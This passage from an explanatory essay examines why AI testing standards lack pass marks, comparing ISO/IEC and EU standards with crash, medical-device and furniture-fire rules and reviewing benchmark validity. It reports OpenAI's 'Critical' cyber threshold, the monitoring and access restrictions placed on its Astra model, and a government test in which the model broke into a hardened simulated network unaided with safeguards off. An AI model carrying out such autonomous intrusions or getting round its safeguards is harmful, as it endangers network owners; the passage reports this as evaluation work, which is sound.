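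TS 42119-3, another part of the series, gives guidance on verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. TS 42119-7 gives guidance on red teaming for any type of AI. According to MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, parts 2 and 3 both cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations do not require anyone to run the benchmarks or reach a particular score.

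An older specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213, is closer to a true test method. It describes how to measure the performance of programs that sort things into classes, such as scans with and without signs of a stroke. Two laboratories that follow it should calculate the share of missed strokes in the same way, but it doesn't set a maximum share that a hospital should tolerate.

TS 42119-8 would do something similar for chatbots and other systems that respond to text with text. Singapore proposed it, and the responsible committee, SC 42, considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). BSI, Britain's national standards body, posted the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. It covers benchmarks, red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. It describes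 today's methods as fragmented and aims to make results reproducible and comparable, but it excludes specific quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts.

That omission makes results harder to compare. Suppose two laboratories test a chatbot under the same standard, one with 50 prompts and the other with 1,000, and neither finds a failure. Both might report a clean result, but at 95 percent confidence, the first can rule out only failure rates above 5.8 percent, while the second can rule out rates above 0.3 percent.

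The committee still has good reasons to leave the number out. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs less testing than one that gives medical advice, and a standard that takes years to write and revise can't keep up with new models. The committee could solve most of the problem by requiring testers to state the highest failure rate consistent with their results.

SC 42 has also studied whether target values could vary with the stakes. ISO/IEC TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, published in July 2026, contrasts a simple model that estimates people's disposable income to target advertisements with a large neural network that makes the same estimate for a bank's home loan decisions. Holding the advertising model to the bank's standard would be wasteful, and it would be reckless to let the bank's model meet only the advertising standard. The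 report defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made", which is closer to a pass mark than to a set of exam questions. But it is a technical report, which in ISO's system informs readers and sets no requirements. It examines whether graded benchmarking is feasible, works through three cases, including a system that generates treatment plans, and identifies gaps that must be filled before companies can have guidance. The committee is therefore at an earlier stage than NHTSA was when it argued over 15 or 36 milliseconds.

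NIST has also written guidance on benchmark evaluation. Companies follow it voluntarily, and NIST is not a regulator, so it can't turn a recommended measurement method into a binding limit.

The table sorts the documents by what they contain. None of them contains a pass mark for a model.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI terms and concepts | Published 2022 | Vocabulary |
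| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | Published 2023 | Process |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 | Process, with a catalogue of test methods |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Reached publication stage | Process and test methods |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Listed in the series by November 2025 | Guidance on a test method |
| TS 42119-8 | Chatbots and other text systems | Proposal, discussed April 2026 | Test method without numbers |
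| TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Published 2022 | Test method |
| TR 42106 | Graded benchmarking | Published July 2026 | Study, no requirements |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the EU's AI Act | In the Official Journal, October 2026 | Process |

### What following EN 18286 proves

EN 18286 has more legal weight than the others because it is a *harmonised standard*, meaning one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. It is the first such standard for the AI Act, and *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, says it "changes everything". The two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

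CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard from October 2025, changes how AI providers can show that they are well run. Its main purpose is to help providers of high-risk systems meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. Under the draft, a provider works out which legal requirements apply and writes a strategy for meeting them. It makes named people responsible, checks that staff are competent, and plans how to test the system and manage its data and suppliers. After the sale, it monitors the system, controls changes and reports serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

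For the maker of the hiring tool, this means having a procedure for testing whether the tool treats men and women fairly. The standard sets no pass mark. The company could require that women be selected at no less than 0.8 or 0.9 times the rate for men, or it could choose a different measure.

Under the Act, a product that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities take it to meet the matching legal requirements unless somebody shows otherwise. The European Commission's formal request for the standards describes this presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, and only to the requirements that a standard covers. Those articles deal with risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Good quality management does not create a presumption that the hiring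 tool is accurate or that a recruiter can effectively overrule it. Because Article 17 is outside the range the Commission gives, it is less clear whether EN 18286 brings a formal presumption even for that article, though CEN and CENELEC present the standard as a clearer route to showing compliance with it.

The provider therefore sets its own pass mark for accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level, and the first harmonised standard requires the provider to have a process for meeting its legal duties, but neither gives a figure. The American crash rule sets the limit and lets the carmaker choose the airbag.

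### Why nobody has set the limits

NHTSA's researchers could compare each chest measurement with the injuries that followed. Setting a limit for a chatbot in the same way would require knowing how many more people come to harm when its safety score is 87 than when it is 92, and no curve relating scores to harm exists for general-purpose models. Scores also depend heavily on who marks the answers, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found, so the choice of scorer could decide whether a model met a limit.

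AI harms are hard to put on one scale. Doctors can rank a broken rib below a torn aorta, but it is much less clear how to rank bad tax advice, a leaked diagnosis and an unfair job rejection. A single limit on "unsafe answers" would have to add these harms together.

A limit also requires agreement on what the product should and should not do, as the risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. In engineering, verifying something means checking it against requirements it could fail to meet. A metal rod, for example, is rated to bear a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures. An engineer can test all of these, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. Language models have no comparable specification. Red teams look for the failures they already know about, without an agreed list of what to check or any way to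 rule out unsuitable uses. Manheim concludes that until there is a standard, nobody can call a model safe or even partly safe, and that checking its safety is "meaningless".

Readers objected to that last step. One pointed out that a rod in a car is just as strong with or without a written standard. Another said that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a formal definition. When outside testers tried and failed to make GPT-4 do dangerous things, that was at least some evidence that it is hard to make it do them. Manheim accepted part of this and offered a narrower version of his title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to describe how it could be unsafe in that respect.

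The narrower claim is convincing and is enough to explain why the limits are missing. Red teaming without a specification can reveal dangers, but a system can't pass it, because nobody has defined a pass. The remedy Manheim has in mind is to state what a system will be used for and match the standard to that use. This is practical for the hiring tool, but for a general-purpose model it would require a list of nearly everything people do with language.

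Even with a complete specification, some limits would be political decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the warehouse jobs, and 50 of the men and 35 of the women have a forklift licence. A tool that selects exactly the licensed applicants selects women at 0.7 times the rate for men. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to turn away seven licensed men or take on five women without a licence. The employer can measure the effects of each choice, but which one is fair depends on discrimination law, on whether the job needs a licence, and on what people in Belgium think employers owe to applicants.

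Engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to settle this, since nobody elected them and no court supervises them. NHTSA's 63 mm limit is also a value judgement, because a tighter limit would spare some people a serious injury and cost others money, but Congress gave the agency the power to make that judgement. For AI, legislators have mostly asked for "appropriate" results and left the details to standards committees, which can't properly supply them.

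### The example of medical devices

Defenders of the AI standards can reply that a mature safety system may depend heavily on process. Medical device makers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard, and the draft of EN 18286 suggests that they build its requirements into their existing procedures. ISO 14971, the main standard for managing the risks of medical devices, doesn't set acceptable levels of risk either. It requires manufacturers to set and justify their own criteria, and surgeons use devices made under these rules every day.

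The American crash rule hasn't always required a crash test. Makers of buses built from 1972 onwards could either meet the injury limits for the driver or fit a seat belt that complied with another standard. A rule can reduce deaths by requiring sensible equipment or good habits well before anyone can measure the result properly.

This is a fair defence of writing process standards first, but a weaker defence of stopping there. Standards for electrical medical equipment also limit the current that may leak into a patient, so a device from a well-managed factory can still fail a test. Makers have to state what a device is for and provide evidence that it works for that purpose, and for riskier devices someone outside the company examines the evidence. ISO 13485 matters as much as it does because these other requirements also apply. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can be certified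 for good management, but the model has no stated purpose narrow enough to test and no equivalent of the leakage limit.

The history of the HIC suggests that regulators can set a useful limit without a complete theory. NHTSA regulated head injuries for decades with a formula derived from skull fractures. An equally rough limit for AI might be possible where the harm is narrow and easy to count, such as missed strokes. But the skull data came from tests that linked harder blows to a higher chance of fracture. An AI benchmark with no demonstrated link to harm would be a worse starting point, because developers would train their models to meet the limit whether or not anyone became safer.

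### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

With no public limits to meet, leading developers have written their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. Its highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

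This is more specific than "dangerous", but it contains no number. OpenAI decides how many systems are "many" and how strong their defences must be, using its own tests and the opinion of experts. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. OpenAI applied this vague threshold cautiously, acting because it could not show that the model was below it, whereas NHTSA has to find a fault before it fails a child seat.

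Reaching the "Critical" level did not keep GPT-6 Astra off the market. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its activity for dangerous actions, including during training. After delaying public access, OpenAI unveiled Astra on 3 September as the first model at that level, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. OpenAI says it trained the model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as a possible high risk.

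The threshold therefore works more like a hazard class than a pass mark. Transport rules allow liquids whose vapour catches fire at a low temperature, but require stricter packaging for them. Governments set that temperature and the packaging rules, whereas OpenAI set its own threshold and response. California law requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, but lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

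Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own test of Astra's hacking ability on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest such network it has made. Its researchers reviewed the security of the network's design and deliberately left no route for an attacker, as the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

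Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about this network. They imply that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions, by the same reasoning that turns 1,000 clean answers into a maximum failure rate. Those conditions favoured the model, because a setup error gave it a head start and no security team was watching. The test also used a single simulated network, while the first part of OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems. The result fits the second part better, since the model worked out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

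The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured what they can do rather than what the public can get them to do. A crash laboratory, by contrast, tests the car as customers buy it, with the airbags connected. To set a limit for the public version of a model, testers would have to leave the safeguards on and measure how often a determined user gets past them.

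No rule attaches a consequence to the institute's finding, either. The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, without NHTSA's power to order a recall. If every attempt had failed, OpenAI could still have kept its "Critical" rating, and the successes do not oblige it to strengthen its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That advice is for network owners and places no condition on the sale of the model.

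## How research becomes a standard

Britain's AI Security Institute can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but nobody is required to act on the result. For most industrial products, a committee turns research into requirements by agreeing on a document. Its members can agree on requirements that lack good evidence, and they can also take years to act on sound research.

### From proposal to publication

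ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each committee has a core of active members that have promised to vote. The ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook, set out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or committee explains why a standard is needed | 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of the active members voting, with four or five countries offering experts |
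| Preparation | Experts write working drafts | No fixed time | The experts, by agreement |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a draft | 8 to 16 weeks a round | The committee, by consensus |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the active members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text, unless the committee can skip this step | 8 weeks | The same majorities |
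| Publication | ISO edits and publishes the text | A few weeks | No vote |
| Review | Members confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | At least every five years | The committee, after a ballot |

Suppose 30 active members and 10 other countries vote at the enquiry stage. If 20 active members vote in favour, 10 vote against, and the other 10 countries all approve, the draft passes. The votes against are 10 of 40, exactly the quarter allowed, so one more would defeat it.

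Experts introduce most of the evidence while drafting the standard, drawing on published studies, their own test data and often their employers' internal procedures. National bodies can add evidence in their comments, which the committee has to answer. But no stage requires anyone to show that products meeting the standard hurt fewer people. At the enquiry stage, a vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons, while a vote in favour needs none.

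ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. Consensus is a sensible way to choose the dimensions of a shipping container, because almost any dimensions work if everyone uses the same ones. It is less reliable for choosing safety tests, because countries can unanimously approve a test that is useless.

### What sound research needs

A safety test reflects sound research if it meets five conditions. These conditions apply to standards that measure a product, not to process standards such as ISO 9001.

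The standard must first define the quantity it measures. A head acceleration of 60 *g* means the same thing to a carmaker and an insurer. But "fairness" in a hiring tool might mean that the tool selects men and women at equal rates or judges both equally accurately, and a tool can do one without the other. If the standard doesn't specify which meaning applies, two laboratories can follow it correctly and measure different things.

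Different laboratories must also get about the same result from the same product. Standards bodies check this by sending identical samples to several laboratories. ISO 5725, the standard for such studies, separates the spread of repeated results within one laboratory, *s*<sub>r</sub>, from the spread between laboratories, *s*<sub>L</sub>, and combines them:

$$s_R=\sqrt{s_L^2+s_r^2}$$

If two laboratories each test the same product once, their results should differ by less than 2.8 times *s*<sub>R</sub> in 95 percent of cases, where *s*<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation that combines variation within and between laboratories. Suppose a chatbot's safety score has a standard deviation of 1 point within a laboratory and 3 points between laboratories. Then *s*<sub>R</sub> is about 3.2 points, and the results of two honest laboratories could differ by almost 9 points. If the pass mark were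 85, the same chatbot might pass with 88 in one laboratory and fail with 80 in the other.

A precise test can still measure something irrelevant, so a standard needs evidence linking the measurement to harm. NHTSA had that evidence for chest compression before it set a limit, but for medicine bottles, Rodgers provided it only years after the rule took effect.

The public should know whom the experts work for. A chemist employed by a flame retardant maker may know more about burning foam than anyone else in the room, and her employer's interest doesn't make her wrong. But if the others know about that interest, they can tell which of her claims to check.

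Finally, somebody has to revise the standard when the evidence changes. NHTSA changed its crash rule in 1997 after airbags killed children. ISO committees can revise a standard at its five-year review, but they can also confirm an outdated text because nobody volunteers to rewrite it.

### California's sofa test

California's rule on furniture fires shows that a test can be clear and repeatable and still fail. Technical Bulletin 117, which took effect in 1975, required bare foam to resist a small flame held to it for 12 seconds. Furniture makers met the requirement cheaply by adding flame retardants, and many used the treated foam in furniture for the whole country because California was such a large market. In 2012, researchers led by the chemist Heather Stapleton found flame retardants in 85 percent of the foam samples they analysed from 102 American couches.

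The test applied a flame to bare foam, but the foam in a real sofa is covered with fabric. Once the fabric catches fire, its flames are much larger than the one in the test. The fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas burned full-sized chairs at the US National Bureau of Standards in the early 1980s and found that those with TB 117 foam burned about as fiercely as those with ordinary foam. In 2012 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that treated foam gave no practically significant extra protection against open flames. The test also didn't cover the main cause of deadly furniture fires, cigarettes smouldering on the upholstery.

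Fire deaths in California fell while the rule was in force, but they fell at a similar rate in states without such a rule. Critics took this as a sign that the rule had not helped. Burning the chairs gave better evidence than this comparison, which is weak because people in other states were also buying the treated furniture, and because smoking declined and smoke alarms spread everywhere.

Meanwhile, the chemicals escaped from the foam into house dust and from there into people. Studies have found that children exposed to more of one common group of these chemicals before birth tend to score lower on intelligence tests. Manufacturers stopped making the most widely used mixture in the United States at the end of 2004, but TB 117 remained in force, so they replaced the mixture with other flame retardants, some of which also raised health concerns.

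In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* published an investigation into why the rule had lasted. Citizens for Fire Safety, which had opposed changes to it, presented itself as a coalition of firefighters, doctors and community leaders, but its only members were the three largest makers of flame retardants. A burn surgeon who testified on its side told California legislators about a baby who had died in a fire on an untreated pillow, and the newspaper found that no such baby had existed. The industry also cited a 1988 study by Babrauskas in which flame retardants gave people far more time to escape. He told the reporters that the industry had distorted his results, because the treated products in that study contained much more flame retardant than ordinary furniture. Cigarette makers, who preferred treated sofas to a requirement for cigarettes that go out by themselves, had also helped by cultivating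 fire safety officials who campaigned for furniture rules.

California replaced the test in 2013. The new test puts a smouldering cigarette on a small mock-up of a seat, with the fabric over the filling, and makers can pass it without flame retardants. The chemical industry criticised it for not testing resistance to candles and lighters, but the old test had not protected real sofas from them either. The US government made the new test a national requirement in 2021.

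TB 117 defined a measurement that laboratories could repeat, but the measurement was not linked to harm. Some of the people defending the standard hid their interests, and California took three decades to act on the evidence from the burning chairs. A state agency wrote TB 117, so bad standards do not come only from private committees.

### How AI benchmarks measure up

The largest review of AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters*, suggests that many lack even a broadly accepted definition of what they measure. Researchers started with 46,114 papers that leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them down with keywords and an AI model. Then 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks that remained. Of these, 78.2 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". That leaves about four in ten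 benchmarks with a broadly accepted definition.

Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, so a rival's score of 84 could easily be luck. About 39 percent of benchmarks drew at least some of their questions from whatever material was easy to get. This can distort a score in ways that are hard to see. Exams that forbid calculators, for example, use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model can do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers.

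Of the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers counted modest evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. None of this evidence is as strong as the link NHTSA had between chest compression and injuries.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out the private tests that companies and governments run, which may be better or worse.

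Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks directly instead of reading the papers about them. They ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks, which they sorted by what each was meant to measure. Like Khan and Hadfield-Menell, they checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. The safety rankings often agreed only weakly. The capability benchmarks often failed to separate reasoning from knowledge, since tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge as closely as with each other. In some cases, the format of the questions or the marking affected the rankings more than the subject did.

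Accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new commercial model. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias that asks questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. Sometimes the text contains the answer, and sometimes the model should reply that it can't tell instead of relying on a stereotype. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. A model with good reading comprehension does well on BBQ even if it is biased in other settings.

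Two bias benchmarks can agree only weakly and still both be good, because "bias" may cover several separate things and each benchmark may measure a different one. A standard would still have to specify which kind of bias it meant. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, call this missing step *systematization*, which means turning a broad concept into an explicit account in measurable terms. They built AI tools to help with the work because it takes a lot of time and thought. A tool can list ten meanings of fairness for a hiring system, but people still have to choose among them.

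*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and reaches similar criticisms. It covers works whose main subject is the limits of benchmarks, so it is a good catalogue of problems but can't show how common each one is.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) draws three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: measurements must apply to real-world performance, researchers must keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and shared norms for evaluation. The essay presents no new data, but the reviews support its first two points, and FrontierMath illustrates the third.

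FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch released it in November 2024 and disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this access. Readers of the scores had reason to want this information even if OpenAI did not train on the problems. Before adopting such a benchmark, a committee would need to ask who funded it and who had access to it.

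### Agree first, then test?

Abdu and Jacobs think the deeper problem is authority. In their account, a standard gets its legitimacy partly from technical expertise and partly from deliberation, which includes voting rules, balanced representation and procedures for handling objections. A company's evaluation usually hasn't gone through this process. A small group designs it, often with little concern for conflicts of interest, and the company releases it when it likes. When officials then treat the evaluation like a standard, they give the company the authority of a standards body even though it hasn't gone through the deliberation that would justify it.

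A company that designs safety tests also gets a reputation for expertise in subjects far from computing. Abdu and Jacobs point to OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety", which covered child protection, bias and elections. Designing a test of how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager involves judgements about childhood and parents' rights, and the company makes them whether or not it has any special competence in those subjects.

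Abdu and Jacobs also see the comparison with product safety as a way to put off regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs take this as a case for research instead of rules. But they also describe AI evaluations as fundamentally lacking in rigour, so they agree with him about the state of the science. His argument would be a delaying tactic only if he thought every rule had to wait for better tests. Some rules don't have to wait, such as a requirement that companies report accidents.

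They recommend that policymakers make sure agreed standards come before evaluations, and that the public has a voice in both. They don't think making evaluations look more like standards would be enough, because that would strengthen the authority evaluations have borrowed without settling what AI should do. They also don't want to abolish evaluations, since any good standard would need them.

The advice to put "standards first" makes more sense if it means first agreeing on which harm to prevent and whose interests count. Researchers can then develop a measurement, and a committee can decide whether it is good enough to require. Taken literally, "standards first" is the wrong order. NHTSA needed a working side-impact test before it could write its rule for child seats, and California's sofa test became a standard before the evidence was available.

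There is a reasonable case for setting standards before all this is finished. The head injury criterion was useful despite its rough origins. Without official standards, companies still test, but they use something else. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a patchwork of industry frameworks that appear faster than formal standards and let companies choose the one that suits them. An early standard would at least give everyone the same imperfect test, and researchers would learn where it fails.

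ISO already has document types for this purpose. A technical specification, such as the TS 42119 series on AI testing, needs the support of two-thirds of the active members voting in the committee and can skip the wider enquiry. A publicly available specification needs only a simple majority, and ISO withdraws it after six years at most unless members convert it into a more permanent document.

That expiry date is important. TB 117 was a cheap early answer to a real problem, and it created an industry with a reason to defend it. If California had made the rule lapse after six years unless somebody showed that it reduced fires, the chemical makers would have had to produce the evidence. Six years is too long for AI, but a shorter period could work. A provisional test of companion chatbots might lapse after 18 months unless somebody showed that its scores were connected to complaints or injuries.

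Early standards depend even more on company experts, because much of what is known about new models isn't public. Developers know what went into the training data, see real conversations with users and can examine a model's internal activity. A committee without them might require a test that no laboratory could run. Experts with an interest can still be useful, but in the case of the sofa rule, legislators should have known who was paying the experts.

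### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Outsiders can't easily find out who sits on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, which run the committee, don't publish its membership, and participants promise not to reveal who else attended. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list from LinkedIn and other public sources. It identified 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together making up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

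The European Commission describes the committee differently, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply doesn't give the number of answers or the figures for each group.

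Neither count is conclusive. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in its list, but consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, so they may mention their committee work there more often than civil servants do. The questionnaire covers only people who chose to answer it. The committee is also larger than either sample may suggest, with more than 200 experts according to the Commission and over 300 according to ITU. Independent experts may be hard to classify if they have paying clients.

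Headcounts are a poor guide to influence because national delegations vote, not individuals. A company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar arguments and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position its members agreed on at home, but someone with the time to attend every meeting can also influence that position.

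Other groups also have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. Consumer and trade union organisations receive EU money to take part but have no vote. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning to EN 18286, the first finished standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

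A dispute over that standard shows why interests matter. American companies wanted Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, as its quality management standard, and an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push" for it. The Commission rejected it for this purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act focuses on risk to people's health, safety and rights. This seemingly technical choice of definition would have decided whom the standard protected. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed an applicant's right to fair treatment against its own business opportunities.

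In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to have consultants name their clients. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the committee would have to make broad choices about protecting fundamental rights as well as technical choices. She also noted that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

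The Commission replied in February 2026 that standards become part of EU law only once it lists them in the Official Journal, so the public has no comparable right to see drafts and minutes. It said that publishing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude AI companies, whose technical knowledge the committee needs and who will be the main users of the standards.

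The last argument is a convincing reason not to exclude companies, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A committee could list a Microsoft engineer's employer next to her name and still let her argue and draft. The argument also doesn't justify keeping drafts secret, because people affected by a standard can influence it most before it becomes law. ETUC's trade union publication *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body. But by then the experts have already written a full draft.

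Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open, and made several suggestions, which she can't force it to follow. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

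### Three years for a standard, two for a benchmark

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request. The others were still unfinished, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It directs developers of those models to a code of practice instead, which does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard can.

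In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were not yet available. The rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The postponement gives makers of hiring tools more time to prepare, but job applicants have to wait longer for the rules to protect them.

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of the people it interviewed suspected large companies of stalling, though they offered no proof. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it also found more ordinary problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. In late 2025 JTC 21 adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing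 with comments.

When it became clear that the standards would be late, Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and her colleagues proposed that the Commission write its own *common specifications*, an official substitute for missing standards, through a more open process (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so for the time being, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

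In October the European Commission proposed broader reforms that would clarify when it can use common specifications, let companies rely on interim results from standards committees, and strengthen the duty to include civil society and small firms. The average time to develop a European standard would fall from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the reforms.

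An AI benchmark can become outdated before a standard based on it is published. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of its problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted that they would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. In October 2026, he reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had reached 94 percent by September. If an ISO committee had started work on a standard based on FrontierMath the day it was released and taken the usual three years, it would have published the standard in late 2027, more than a year after the benchmark had become too easy to tell the best models apart.

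A safety test can be useful even when every product passes it. A crash test that every new child seat passes still keeps out the seats that would fail. A test of whether a toy bear refuses to discuss matches could also stay useful after every bear on sale had passed it, provided that makers hadn't just trained their bears on the questions. Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated sooner. If the threshold for extra security is solving half of a set of hacking problems, and a year later every model solves nearly all of them, the threshold no longer separates the risky models from the rest.

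Standards bodies already have a way to update part of a standard without reopening all of it. ISO 4217 lists the codes for the world's currencies, such as EUR and JPY. When a country changes its currency, a maintenance agency updates the list without the committee having to spend three years on a new edition. An AI testing standard could divide the work similarly. The committee would agree on how to define the harm, sample questions, mark answers and report uncertainty, and a separate agency would replace the questions several times a year. The agency would have to publish its members' employers and funders, since whoever chooses the questions can make a test easier for one company's models.

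Evidence of harm can take longer to collect than developers take to replace an AI model. Rodgers needed data on deaths from 1964 to 1992 to estimate what child-resistant packaging had achieved, and the bottles hardly changed during that time. A chatbot's developer may replace the model before anyone has counted the injuries it caused. Researchers would therefore have to show that a test score predicts harm across several generations of models, including ones that didn't exist when the committee wrote the test.

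## What trade law asks of a standard

A standard can carry legal weight in world trade before anyone has shown that it prevents harm. That weight comes from the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT), which has bound the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. The agreement supports the Chinese government's argument to NHTSA that the American flammability rule for child seats should match international standards. Its preamble gives more efficient production and easier trade as the reasons for encouraging international standards. Safety appears elsewhere, as a reason a government may restrict trade.

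### What the articles require

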